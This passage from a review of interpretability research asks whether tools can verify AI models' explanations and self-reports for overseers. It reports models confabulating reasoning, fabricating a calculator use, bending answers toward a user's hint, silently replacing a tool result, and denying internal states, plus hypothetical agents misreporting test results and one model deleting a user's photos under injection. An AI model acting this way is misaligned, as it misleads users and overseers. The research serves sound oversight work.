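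They also try to reduce false claims directly. In the last 50 rounds of training, Claude Opus 4.8 compares each description with the text and several possible continuations, then rewards correct specific claims and penalises false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. But when the researchers used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For an announcement about a Korean language programme, the standard NLA confidently named the wrong universities, while the NLA with the added reward described it only as an academic event involving Korean language or culture. Using the reward only in the last 50 rounds avoided most of this vagueness.

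*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method in which a description has to distinguish between ranges of possible activations instead of matching a single one. Two ranges can have the same average, and the ordinary loss then doesn't reward the verbalizer for distinguishing them. Across models from the Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families, the new method kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of confabulation. That growth suggests that the flat rate of false claims on Claude models doesn't hold for every NLA.

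Both approaches measure confabulation by comparing claims with the text. Bazzani and Mossing instruct the judge to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, since nobody can check them. The extra training could thus make a verbalizer more accurate about what a test log contains but no more accurate about whether the agent meant to mislead. An overseer who found every checkable claim in a description correct might then trust its claims about intent too much.

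## Can a tool check a model's account of why it did something?

Claude Haiku 3.5 correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. Asked how it got there, it writes that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used an attribution graph of the answer and found a different method. One path through the model estimated that the sum was about 92, another used a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the two together gave 95.

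The model describes a valid way to add the two numbers, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal that the account is false. The account is probably not insincere. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method, which would make the account a confabulation.

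They also compared the model's written working with its internal activity on harder problems. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it calculated it from the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In a third case, the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model was about to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine.

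The researchers confirmed the backward step by suppressing the features involved, which made the model less likely to write 0.8. They also changed the user's suggested answer. The model's working on the cosine problem changed to reach the new answer, while its working on the square root problem still reached the correct one. Anyone who can prompt the model could run this second test, which is enough to show that the hint determined the cosine result. The graph also shows how the model got from the hint to 0.8.

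When the researchers chose these problems, they already had a good idea of what they would find. An overseer who doubts an agent's explanation of a long task will rarely know what to expect.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*:

1. Train a substitute for the step in each layer that transforms each token's list of numbers separately. The substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, approximates that step's output by adding up contributions from a few active features in a large dictionary. The one for Claude Haiku 3.5 had 30 million features.
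2. Run the model on one prompt and keep its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, add the difference as an error term. On this prompt, the corrected substitute now gives exactly the same output as the model.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution of feature s to feature t is a × w, where a is the activity of s and w is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt.
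4. Drop the features and connections that contribute little to the output word. This typically removes about 90% of the graph's nodes, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.
5. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group related ones by hand.

The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Without the error terms, the largest substitute for a small 18-layer model matched the original's next token in just 50% of test cases. To test the hypothesis, researchers suppress or boost groups of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published some of these successes.

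Many failures come from attention. A graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked what year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to the text just after "(B)" but didn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was right. A graph also couldn't explain why the model used the hint in the cosine problem at all.

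An agent's false report could easily depend on attention. Suppose an agent writes "passed" when the latest log shows two failures, and a graph traces the word to an older log in which every test passed. The overseer would learn where the word came from, but not why the model used the old log instead of the new one.

Error terms can also hide the part of the computation that matters. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace a model's refusal to write malware, which the user had requested in scrambled capitals. Nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't find what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a model may act as it does because something switched a feature off. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 has features for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why it invented an answer,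 researchers would need to know what had suppressed those features, which they would have to add to the graph themselves.

Even a graph with few gaps may describe a different mechanism from the one the model uses. When the researchers changed features in the original model, the substitute predicted the effects a few layers later fairly well, but its predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

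### A calculator result that the model left out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA and an attribution graph together during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told it to report results accurately.

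The model's answer was correct, but a user would reasonably assume that the tool had produced it. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later used that answer instead of the tool's. The graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's output.

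This is fairly good evidence of where the number came from, since two different methods point to the same source. It also counts against the model having misread 492 as 491, but it is much weaker evidence about intent. The descriptions mentioned deception and incorrectness only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer from this timing that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. That may be right, but replacing one number with another takes no planning, so an insincere report could produce the same readings. The NLA might also have detected the mismatch itself and added the idea of deception.

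Another limitation is that the graph explains why the model wrote 491, but not why it failed to mention the conflict, and that omission would mislead the user. Researchers can't trace a sentence the model didn't write, though they could trace whatever it wrote where a warning might have gone.

Testers could get better evidence by changing the prompt. They could give the model a sum that is too hard for it to do alone. If the model's own calculation had replaced the tool's result in the original case, it should now report the tool's number. They could also tell the model that the user can see the tool's output. If it then mentioned the conflict, its earlier silence would seem to have depended on what the user could find out, which would suggest concealment.

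### Testing reasons by editing the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of experiment to test whether interpretability tools help explain ordinary behaviour. Their system takes prompts mostly from real conversations and collects 30 responses to each from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses and writes a yes-or-no question to identify it. Opus then runs 10 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model counts how often the behaviour occurs. The change in this rate is the ground truth, because it shows whether the edit mattered even if Opus is wrong about why.

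In one conversation, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the parameters a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

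Other edits narrowed down the cause. Gemma made the mistake about 57% of the time with the names "upper" and "lower", so it doesn't depend on the exact words "max" and "min". It made the mistake about 93% of the time when given only the function, so the rest of the script wasn't responsible. Gemma apparently relied on what the names usually mean, even though it often traced the arithmetic correctly first.

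The method can also refute a reason that a model gives. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its chain of thought gave the show's success as the reason. The show was also first on the list. When the system moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

An investigation like this costs roughly $1 to $2, so an overseer who can rerun the model can check many of its explanations cheaply, without access to its internals.

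### What the tools added to the transcript

To test the tools, Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed the rate by at most 15. After filtering, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

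Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It either read only the transcript or could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. The researchers repeated the test with two other models making the predictions. These are the AUROCs:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
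| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The researchers also varied how many tool calls Opus could make and how many tokens each call covered. At every setting, Opus's AUROC with a tool differed from its AUROC with the transcript alone by between −0.012 and +0.004, and no difference was distinguishable from zero. Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for each tool but found none. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, including when it wrote out its reasoning first.

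The tools did influence individual predictions. In an earlier run, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. Opus first guessed from the transcript that the surrounding decompiler output had caused the mistake. The NLA's descriptions repeated the phrase about optimisation and never mentioned decompilers, so Opus correctly concluded instead that Gemma had memorised the association.

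In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

The NLA also tended to make Opus underestimate the effects of edits. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on claims where it did not. Opus may have assumed that if the descriptions did not mention a cause, there was none. For example, Gemma turned a tabloid headline about a television star who "Gave The Crew More Than Expected" into a story about secret charity. Changing "Crew" to "Fans" removed the charity from the story, but the NLA's description of "Crew" mentioned only an old television show,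 and Opus became more confident that the change would not matter.

Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 true claims and found an NLA description that explicitly stated the cause for only three of them (0.6%). Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by just 0.001, because nearly all the information in them was already available from the transcript.

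### Generating explanations and choosing between them

The developers of NLAs recommend the tool as a source of hypotheses, and Karvonen and colleagues tested how much it adds. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predates that paper, and asked each model for its five best guesses at the cause. In every case, the published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the calculator result, it was the first guess in all ten attempts by each model.

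The test has weaknesses. It covered only four behaviours, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. One behaviour, planning rhymes, repeated a result that Lindsey and colleagues published in 2025, which may have been in the training data of at least the newer model. A tool can also draw attention to behaviour that nobody has noticed, and so nobody can describe it yet. Still, the result suggests that once an overseer has noticed that a report omits a tool's output, possible explanations are easy to get. Choosing between them is harder, and the tools in the main experiment didn't help with that.

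Karvonen and colleagues identify three main limits to their negative result. First, the tools could only read the models. The researchers ruled out changing prompts or activations because a predictor that could do so could more or less run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Second, all three tools read activations, but the link between a cause and a behaviour may be visible only in the model's weights or circuits, or may be in the activations but undetectable with current tools. Third, the experiments cover only causes that someone can test by editing a prompt, so they are a proxy for the questions that overseers can't check.

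### Why a causal claim needs an intervention

An agent reports that it left out a login test because the test was slow. A verbalizer might describe its activations as "a slow login test, omitted from the run". This description would be accurate if the slowness caused the omission, but also if the agent noticed that the test was slow and left it out because it expected the test to fail. The agent's explanation implies that it would have run the test if the test had been fast. The description doesn't show this, only that the ideas of slowness and omission were present together.

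A correlational reading can still make a cause more or less plausible. If the tool finds no representation of speed in the activations, the agent's explanation becomes somewhat doubtful, though the tool could have missed it. To find out whether speed was the cause, someone has to change either the information about speed in the prompt or the model's representation of it.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) did both in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They gave two small open models people's accounts of their own ethical conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. In one version of each prompt, the user added that they thought the writer was in the wrong. This lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for the Gemma model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for the DeepSeek model. A keyword search of 500 responses from each model found only 4 from Gemma and 113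 from DeepSeek that acknowledged the suggestion, though it may have missed some.

To trace the suggestion's influence, they fed each model the same written response after both versions of the prompt and compared the probabilities it gave to every next token. Since the response was identical, any difference had to come from the suggestion. They then copied activations from one run into the other at selected tokens, a technique called activation patching, and measured how much of the difference disappeared:

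recovery = 1 − (difference after patching) / (difference before patching)

The difference here is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The researchers patched the question at the end of the prompt and filler tokens in the response, such as line breaks and indentation. Line breaks are probably not the first place someone would look for the suggestion's influence. Recovery was 16.2% for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, well above the recovery from patching the same number of random tokens.

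Im and colleagues present this as a way for activation-based methods to add to written reasoning, in response to the negative result from Karvonen and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because Im and colleagues already knew which cause to look for. Comparing the two prompts was enough to show that it affected the answers. Patching showed part of how it did so, but left more than 80% of the effect unaccounted for. This could help an overseer who already suspects a particular cause, but not one who doesn't know what to look for.

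Patching and steering might also test causes that no simple prompt edit can isolate, such as an objective learned in training. But it is hard to change only the suspected cause. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and tried different layers, then used the layer with the largest effect. With this method, it is easier to confirm that a group of features matters than to establish exactly what the group does.

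### Training models to predict their own behaviour

The same prompt experiments can also be used to train models to explain themselves more accurately. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to give the answer found by experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368.

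Both models improved on conversations they had not seen in training, where they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the transcript alone. They also improved on a different kind of test, in which a user states an opinion about a personal dispute and the model must say whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of cases where it had not. The larger model learned to rank such cases better but still answered yes in only 11% of cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

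An open-ended explanation would be more useful to an overseer than these yes-or-no answers, because it could name a cause that the overseer hadn't considered. The researchers also trained models to write such explanations. After this training, the larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had affected its answer rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but the smaller model did not improve. On ordinary conversations, the trained explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made strong models worse at it, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

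A model's predictions may improve just because it has learned from thousands of examples how models like it behave, not because it is consulting its own internal processes. To distinguish these possibilities, Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model itself can use but an outside observer can't. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 questions about Qwen's behaviour, then did the same with questions about Llama's. A model with privileged access should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but in both cases the other model did just as well.

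Earlier evidence is mixed. Binder and colleagues found no privileged access in tests with planted hints, while Belinda Li and colleagues found some in such tests with the same two models that Karvonen and colleagues used. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it may appear only after a model has learned its general habits, which would take more training on varied conversations than on hints. Larger models could also differ from these two. If the negative result holds, however, an overseer gains nothing by asking the agent for these predictions, because a separate model trained on the same experiments would predict the agent's behaviour equally well. With a separate model, the overseer would also not have to rely on the agent's word.

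## Can a tool check what a model says about its own internal states?

An agent might end its message about the tests by saying that it felt no pressure to finish. Researchers can't test that statement, or a probe for pressure, because they have no correct answers to compare either one against.

For some internal states, researchers can get around this by creating the state themselves. They add a known pattern to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. They know the right answer because they know what they added. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this concept injection and tries it on Anthropic's Claude models:

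1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record the activation just before it replies. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average activation. The numbers left over, v, should represent bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. From just before the question until the end of the reply, replace the activation h at one layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the injection.
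4. On control trials, ask the same question without adding anything.

A correct answer is not enough for Lindsey to call a report introspective. A model can correctly describe itself as a transformer because training taught it to write that, without examining anything. He sets four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the model describes its state correctly.
- **Grounding:** the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
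- **Internality:** the state influences the description inside the model and not through text the model has already written. A model that has just written three sentences about the sea could infer from its own words that something is odd.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers that it is in the state before it describes it. If someone boosts the word "love" inside a model, it may write "I am thinking about love" without having registered anything until that last word.

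Lindsey doesn't show directly that any model meets the fourth criterion. He intends his question to provide indirect evidence, because an impulse to write "bread" does not by itself produce the answer "yes".

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. With the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, counting only replies that claimed detection before mentioning the word. None of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean" and Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, then remarked that the ocean was calm. Strong injections could dominate the reply. For example, a model injected with "dust" reported a faint speck of dust. Even the successful replies included details that nobody can check, such as how the thought felt when it arrived.

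The model also did much worse when nobody had told it about injections. Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, and it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one, but only 2 of 50 replies hinted at the right concept.

Lindsey also tested reports about intentions. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations before that word, the model accepted the word as its own choice. Its claim therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the transcript. But the claim was false, since Lindsey had written the word, so a report can depend on a model's internal states and still mislead an overseer.

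### Noticing a change and knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. They scored noticing and naming separately. The ranges run from the worst layer for injection to the best:

| Model | Noticed an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% |
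| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% |

These rates exclude incoherent replies. Qwen's top score for noticing came at layer 30 and its top score for naming came at layer 70, so no single setting produced both.

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words rather than words related to the concept the researchers had injected. Partial access to that concept should have produced related guesses.

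Even the correct names may not come from introspection, because injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to write about it. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by stopping the injection at the end of the question. Qwen still detected the injection almost as often, but mentioned the concept far less, especially when the injection was in later layers. The wrong guess "apple" typically appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct names took 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. These results suggest that the model first detected something unusual and then worked out what it was, partly because the continuing injection made the word more likely.

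They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's well-known account of human introspection, in which people make up explanations for mental events they can't observe. If an agent reports that something feels off and that the cause is probably worry about a deadline, an overseer might treat the first claim as weak evidence and the second as a guess.

A "no" is much weaker evidence than a "yes". If half of all trials contain an injection and the model never gives a false alarm, a "no" lowers the chance of an injection from 50% to about 32% at Qwen's best layer, but only to 49% at its worst. The best-layer figure may not apply to natural states, because nobody chooses their layer to make them easy to notice.

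How reliable a "yes" is depends on the false alarm rate. Lederman and Mahowald saw no false alarms, but they ran only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, and zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. If the rate were 5% and only 1 conversation in 100 contained the state, about nine in ten of Qwen's "yes" answers would be wrong even at its best layer.

A model's activations can contain a signal of an internal state that the model denies having. Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens, which treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and converts it into scores for the next word. On injected trials where the models answered "no", the middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more than on control trials, and later layers then suppressed that signal. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found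 the same pattern in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's report about a state can therefore change a great deal with the prompt even if the state is the same.

### What else could explain a correct answer

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. With the strongest injection at the earliest layer, the model appeared to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy. But the same injection shifted the model just as far towards "yes" when it was asked whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical.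 *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also reports this problem in small open models.

Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no general bias towards "yes". Lederman and Mahowald found little such bias in their two models on simple factual questions, but more on questions that resembled the original one. Under an injection at layer 30, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect a thought in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias doesn't fully explain its self-reports at that layer. At many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

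A bias towards answering "yes" can't help a model choose between sentences. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers injected concepts at later layers.

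In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or at none, and had three small open models pick a position or answer "none". They read the answer from the model's scores for its first word, before it had written any text from which it could infer the answer. Average accuracy at finding the position ranged from 44% for Llama to 66% for Gemma. These figures probably overstate the models' ability, because the researchers used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in a preliminary test.

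Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are parallel units that carry information between tokens. In each model, 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of the total, influenced whether the model reported a position. They call these gate heads. One or two router heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported. When the researchers copied gate-head outputs from a run with an injection at one word and router-head outputs from a run with an injection at another, the model usually named the word from the router-head run. When they reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still contained the position.

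This shows one way a model can deny a change while information about the change is still present inside it. The reports in this task are also unlikely to be complete fabrications, since the reported position depends on the true one. But they were far from reliable. With one set of shuffled labels, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13.3% of trials without an injection.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that experiments like these have not established introspection. They set two conditions. The task must require privileged access, so that nobody could solve it from the input alone. The report must also come from second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length passed a threshold. Its report would be accurate and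 would depend on the state, but the program would not represent that state as its own.

Some earlier experiments fail the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues had models predict labels computed from their own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict these labels as well as the models did, using only the numbers that represent the input words before the model processes them. When Singh and colleagues used arbitrary labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the most common label.

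Concept injection meets the first condition because it leaves the text unchanged. But in Lindsey's design, an injection is the only unusual thing that can happen, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought on these trials. Even when the models were given a third answer, that the text had influenced them, they could not reliably distinguish the text's influence from an injection.

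Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an unusual internal change is a form of introspection, provided the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Lindsey also has some evidence that models can separate injected concepts from text. When he injected a word while a model read an unrelated sentence, the model could often name the word as a thought and still copy the sentence correctly. All the Claude models did this better than chance. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on Claude. They argue that detecting injections is not enough to show introspection, but they don't claim that models lack it.

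The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" should mean, which an overseer does not need to settle. A crude alarm for unusual activations would help detect tampering even if it were no more introspective than the simple program. It would not help with the agent's claim about pressure, because the agent would have to identify a particular state, which may not be unusual.

### A planted state that models do not report

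In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested a state closer to what overseers might ask about. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in the activations of open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added this direction to three models' activations while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked the models whether anything had changed and, if so, what. The models could answer pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing.

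The models almost never chose pain. Qwen2.5-32B did not choose it in any of 2,880 trials. To test whether a model that named an emotion had merely read it in its own altered writing, Ferrara also showed each model the same transcript without the injection. Across the two smaller models, the injected state added less than 2.5 percentage points to correct answers in 106 of 108 conditions. Leaving the direction active while the model answered made little difference. At about the strength used in the original work, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

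A linear probe could still distinguish pain from sadness with 98% to 100% balanced accuracy at the point where the model was about to answer. The direction also affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B was offered a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and 16% to 29% with the sadness direction.

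"Pain" may be the wrong name for this direction. When Ferrara had a model complete sentences ending in "I feel:", the direction produced words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but none of 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. A model's report could therefore be accurate even if it doesn't choose "pain". However, a wrong name can't explain why Qwen2.5-32B also reported that nothing had changed. It did so in all 17,640 of its reports before Ferrara added extra weights meant to stop it from denying feelings.

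Ferrara trained the two smaller models to report the state, using a small set of added weights, and they named the right condition on every test task. But when he trained them on some states and tested them on others, they usually reported no state or named a similar one from training. The probe has a similar limitation, since he trained it on labelled examples of the directions he had injected.

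### Which internal contents can reach a report

Models may be unable to report a state because its representation has little influence on what they can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured this influence mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation h would change the final layer's activations, at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

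J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

To read an activation, they multiply it by J and apply the model's last step to get a score for every token. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. They call this tool the Jacobian lens. They use the term J-space for the part of an activation that a few of the lens's word directions can account for. The J-space never made up more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

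Because the tool uses effects on output words, it was bound to find some connection with what models report. In a more informative experiment, Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with everything else. They split each concept's pattern into a part inside the J-space, which held a median of only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then tried to replace its choice with another, such as soccer with rugby. They got the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials using the J-space part, but in 5% using the remainder, rescaled to the same size. The remainder's effect fell to zero when they also prevented it from bringing the concept back into the J-space at later layers.

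A probe can read the other 93% or so, so a tool can find a state that the model uses but can't describe. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage in the past tense, although "past" never appeared in the lens readings. When the researchers asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model read the same passage. A question can therefore bring something into the reportable part of an activation. An agent might represent pressure in a reportable form only because it was asked about it, and its answer would then be a poor guide to its state during the work.

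Ferrara's result would make sense if most of the pain direction lay outside the J-space, but testing this would require applying the lens to his models. In its basic form, the lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Even when a model can report a state, its report may be false. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in an *External commentary* that Anthropic invited, note that people often invent explanations of their own mental processes, and suspect that the J-space has a similar limitation. They cite the model that described carrying the 1 when it had added by another method.

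Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, try to find out whether a report is grounded without reading it. They trained models to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about a washing machine's price and noise. The training covered only the choices, but they later asked the models to state the preferences as numbers. Partway through training, a 32-billion-parameter model already chose well, but its stated preferences correlated only weakly with its actual choices (about 0.25). With more training, the correlation rose to 0.83.

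They then scored how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the stated preferences. If a model uses the same information for both, the two sets of scores should be similar. Their similarity averaged 0.34 across 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 across 32 with inaccurate ones. This is a promising way to test grounding, but all the accurate models started from the same late stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the same early stage, so the difference might partly reflect how long the starting model had trained. Preferences that researchers train into a model are also easier to locate than an agent's temporary state during a task.

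### Comparing emotional self-reports with activations

Developers have started to compare what models say about their emotions with what interpretability tools find. To make emotion vectors, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then recorded the model's activations as it read them. Anthropic calls the states that these vectors track "functional emotions", meaning representations that affect behaviour in some of the ways emotions do, whether or not the model feels anything.

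Anthropic used such readings in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's capabilities and risks. According to *Section 5*, an outside summary of the card's welfare assessment, Anthropic interviewed the model about its circumstances and applied linear emotion probes. The model's stated preferences correlated with its internal emotion representations, which Anthropic took as one sign that its self-reports were more reliable than those of earlier models. *Emotion Probes*, from the same summary, describes readings on 450 questions about the model's circumstances, which Mythos Preview represented less negatively than earlier models had. The summary describes agreement among self-reports, behaviour and probes as modest evidence that all three track something real.

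"Modest" seems right, because a probe and a self-report can agree without either reflecting a lasting state. Anthropic took some of these probe readings at the token just before the model's reply. A model about to write a contented answer may already represent contentment at that token, much as it would before writing a contented character's lines. Training could also have taught the model to give calm answers about itself, which might change both the probe reading and the self-report.

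The emotion probes may be measuring something other than emotions. Peiris (2026) gives two explanations that fit the system card's results. The vectors may track functional emotions that drive behaviour, or they may pick up a richer representation of the situation and express it in terms of human emotions. If the second is right, a high reading for "desperate" could mean that the agent represents a failing test and a close deadline. For the most important cases, the card doesn't report both emotion probe readings and evidence from sparse autoencoder features and verbalizers. Peiris therefore proposes comparing them on the same episodes, especially those in which the model strategically concealed something.

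If the agent reports no pressure but a probe for pressure gives a high reading, the report may be insincere. The agent may also be unable to put the state into words, or the probe may be responding to a prompt full of deadlines. An overseer could suppress the pattern the probe detects and see whether the agent stops skipping tests. If it does, the pattern matters for oversight, even if "pressure" is the wrong name for it or no feeling is involved, but the experiment would not show whether the agent was hiding the state. Finding "pressure" among the words in the J-space while the agent denied it would be better evidence of concealment, though the word could be there because of the question itself.

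If the agent instead reports pressure and the probe finds none, the report could be confabulation. People write about deadlines as stressful, so a model trained on their writing might report stress with no corresponding state. The probe could also have been applied to the wrong layer or have missed an unfamiliar form of the state.

If both indicate pressure, researchers can test whether the report depends on the state by strengthening or weakening the pattern and asking again. They would need Ferrara's control, in which the model sees the same transcript without the altered activations. They would also need to ask about someone else's emotions, to check that the change hasn't affected every answer. If only the agent's reports about itself changed, those reports would be grounded in the pattern. This wouldn't establish whether the agent feels anything, because a model could accurately report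 a state that affects its behaviour without experiencing it.

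## What have audits with these tools found that the models did not report?

In an alignment audit, investigators look for goals and habits that a model hasn't mentioned and may deny having, so they don't know in advance what to ask about. Researchers test auditing methods on models with planted behaviours, where they know what the investigators should find. Developers also use some of these methods on new models before release, when nobody knows what there is to find.

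### A model with a hidden objective

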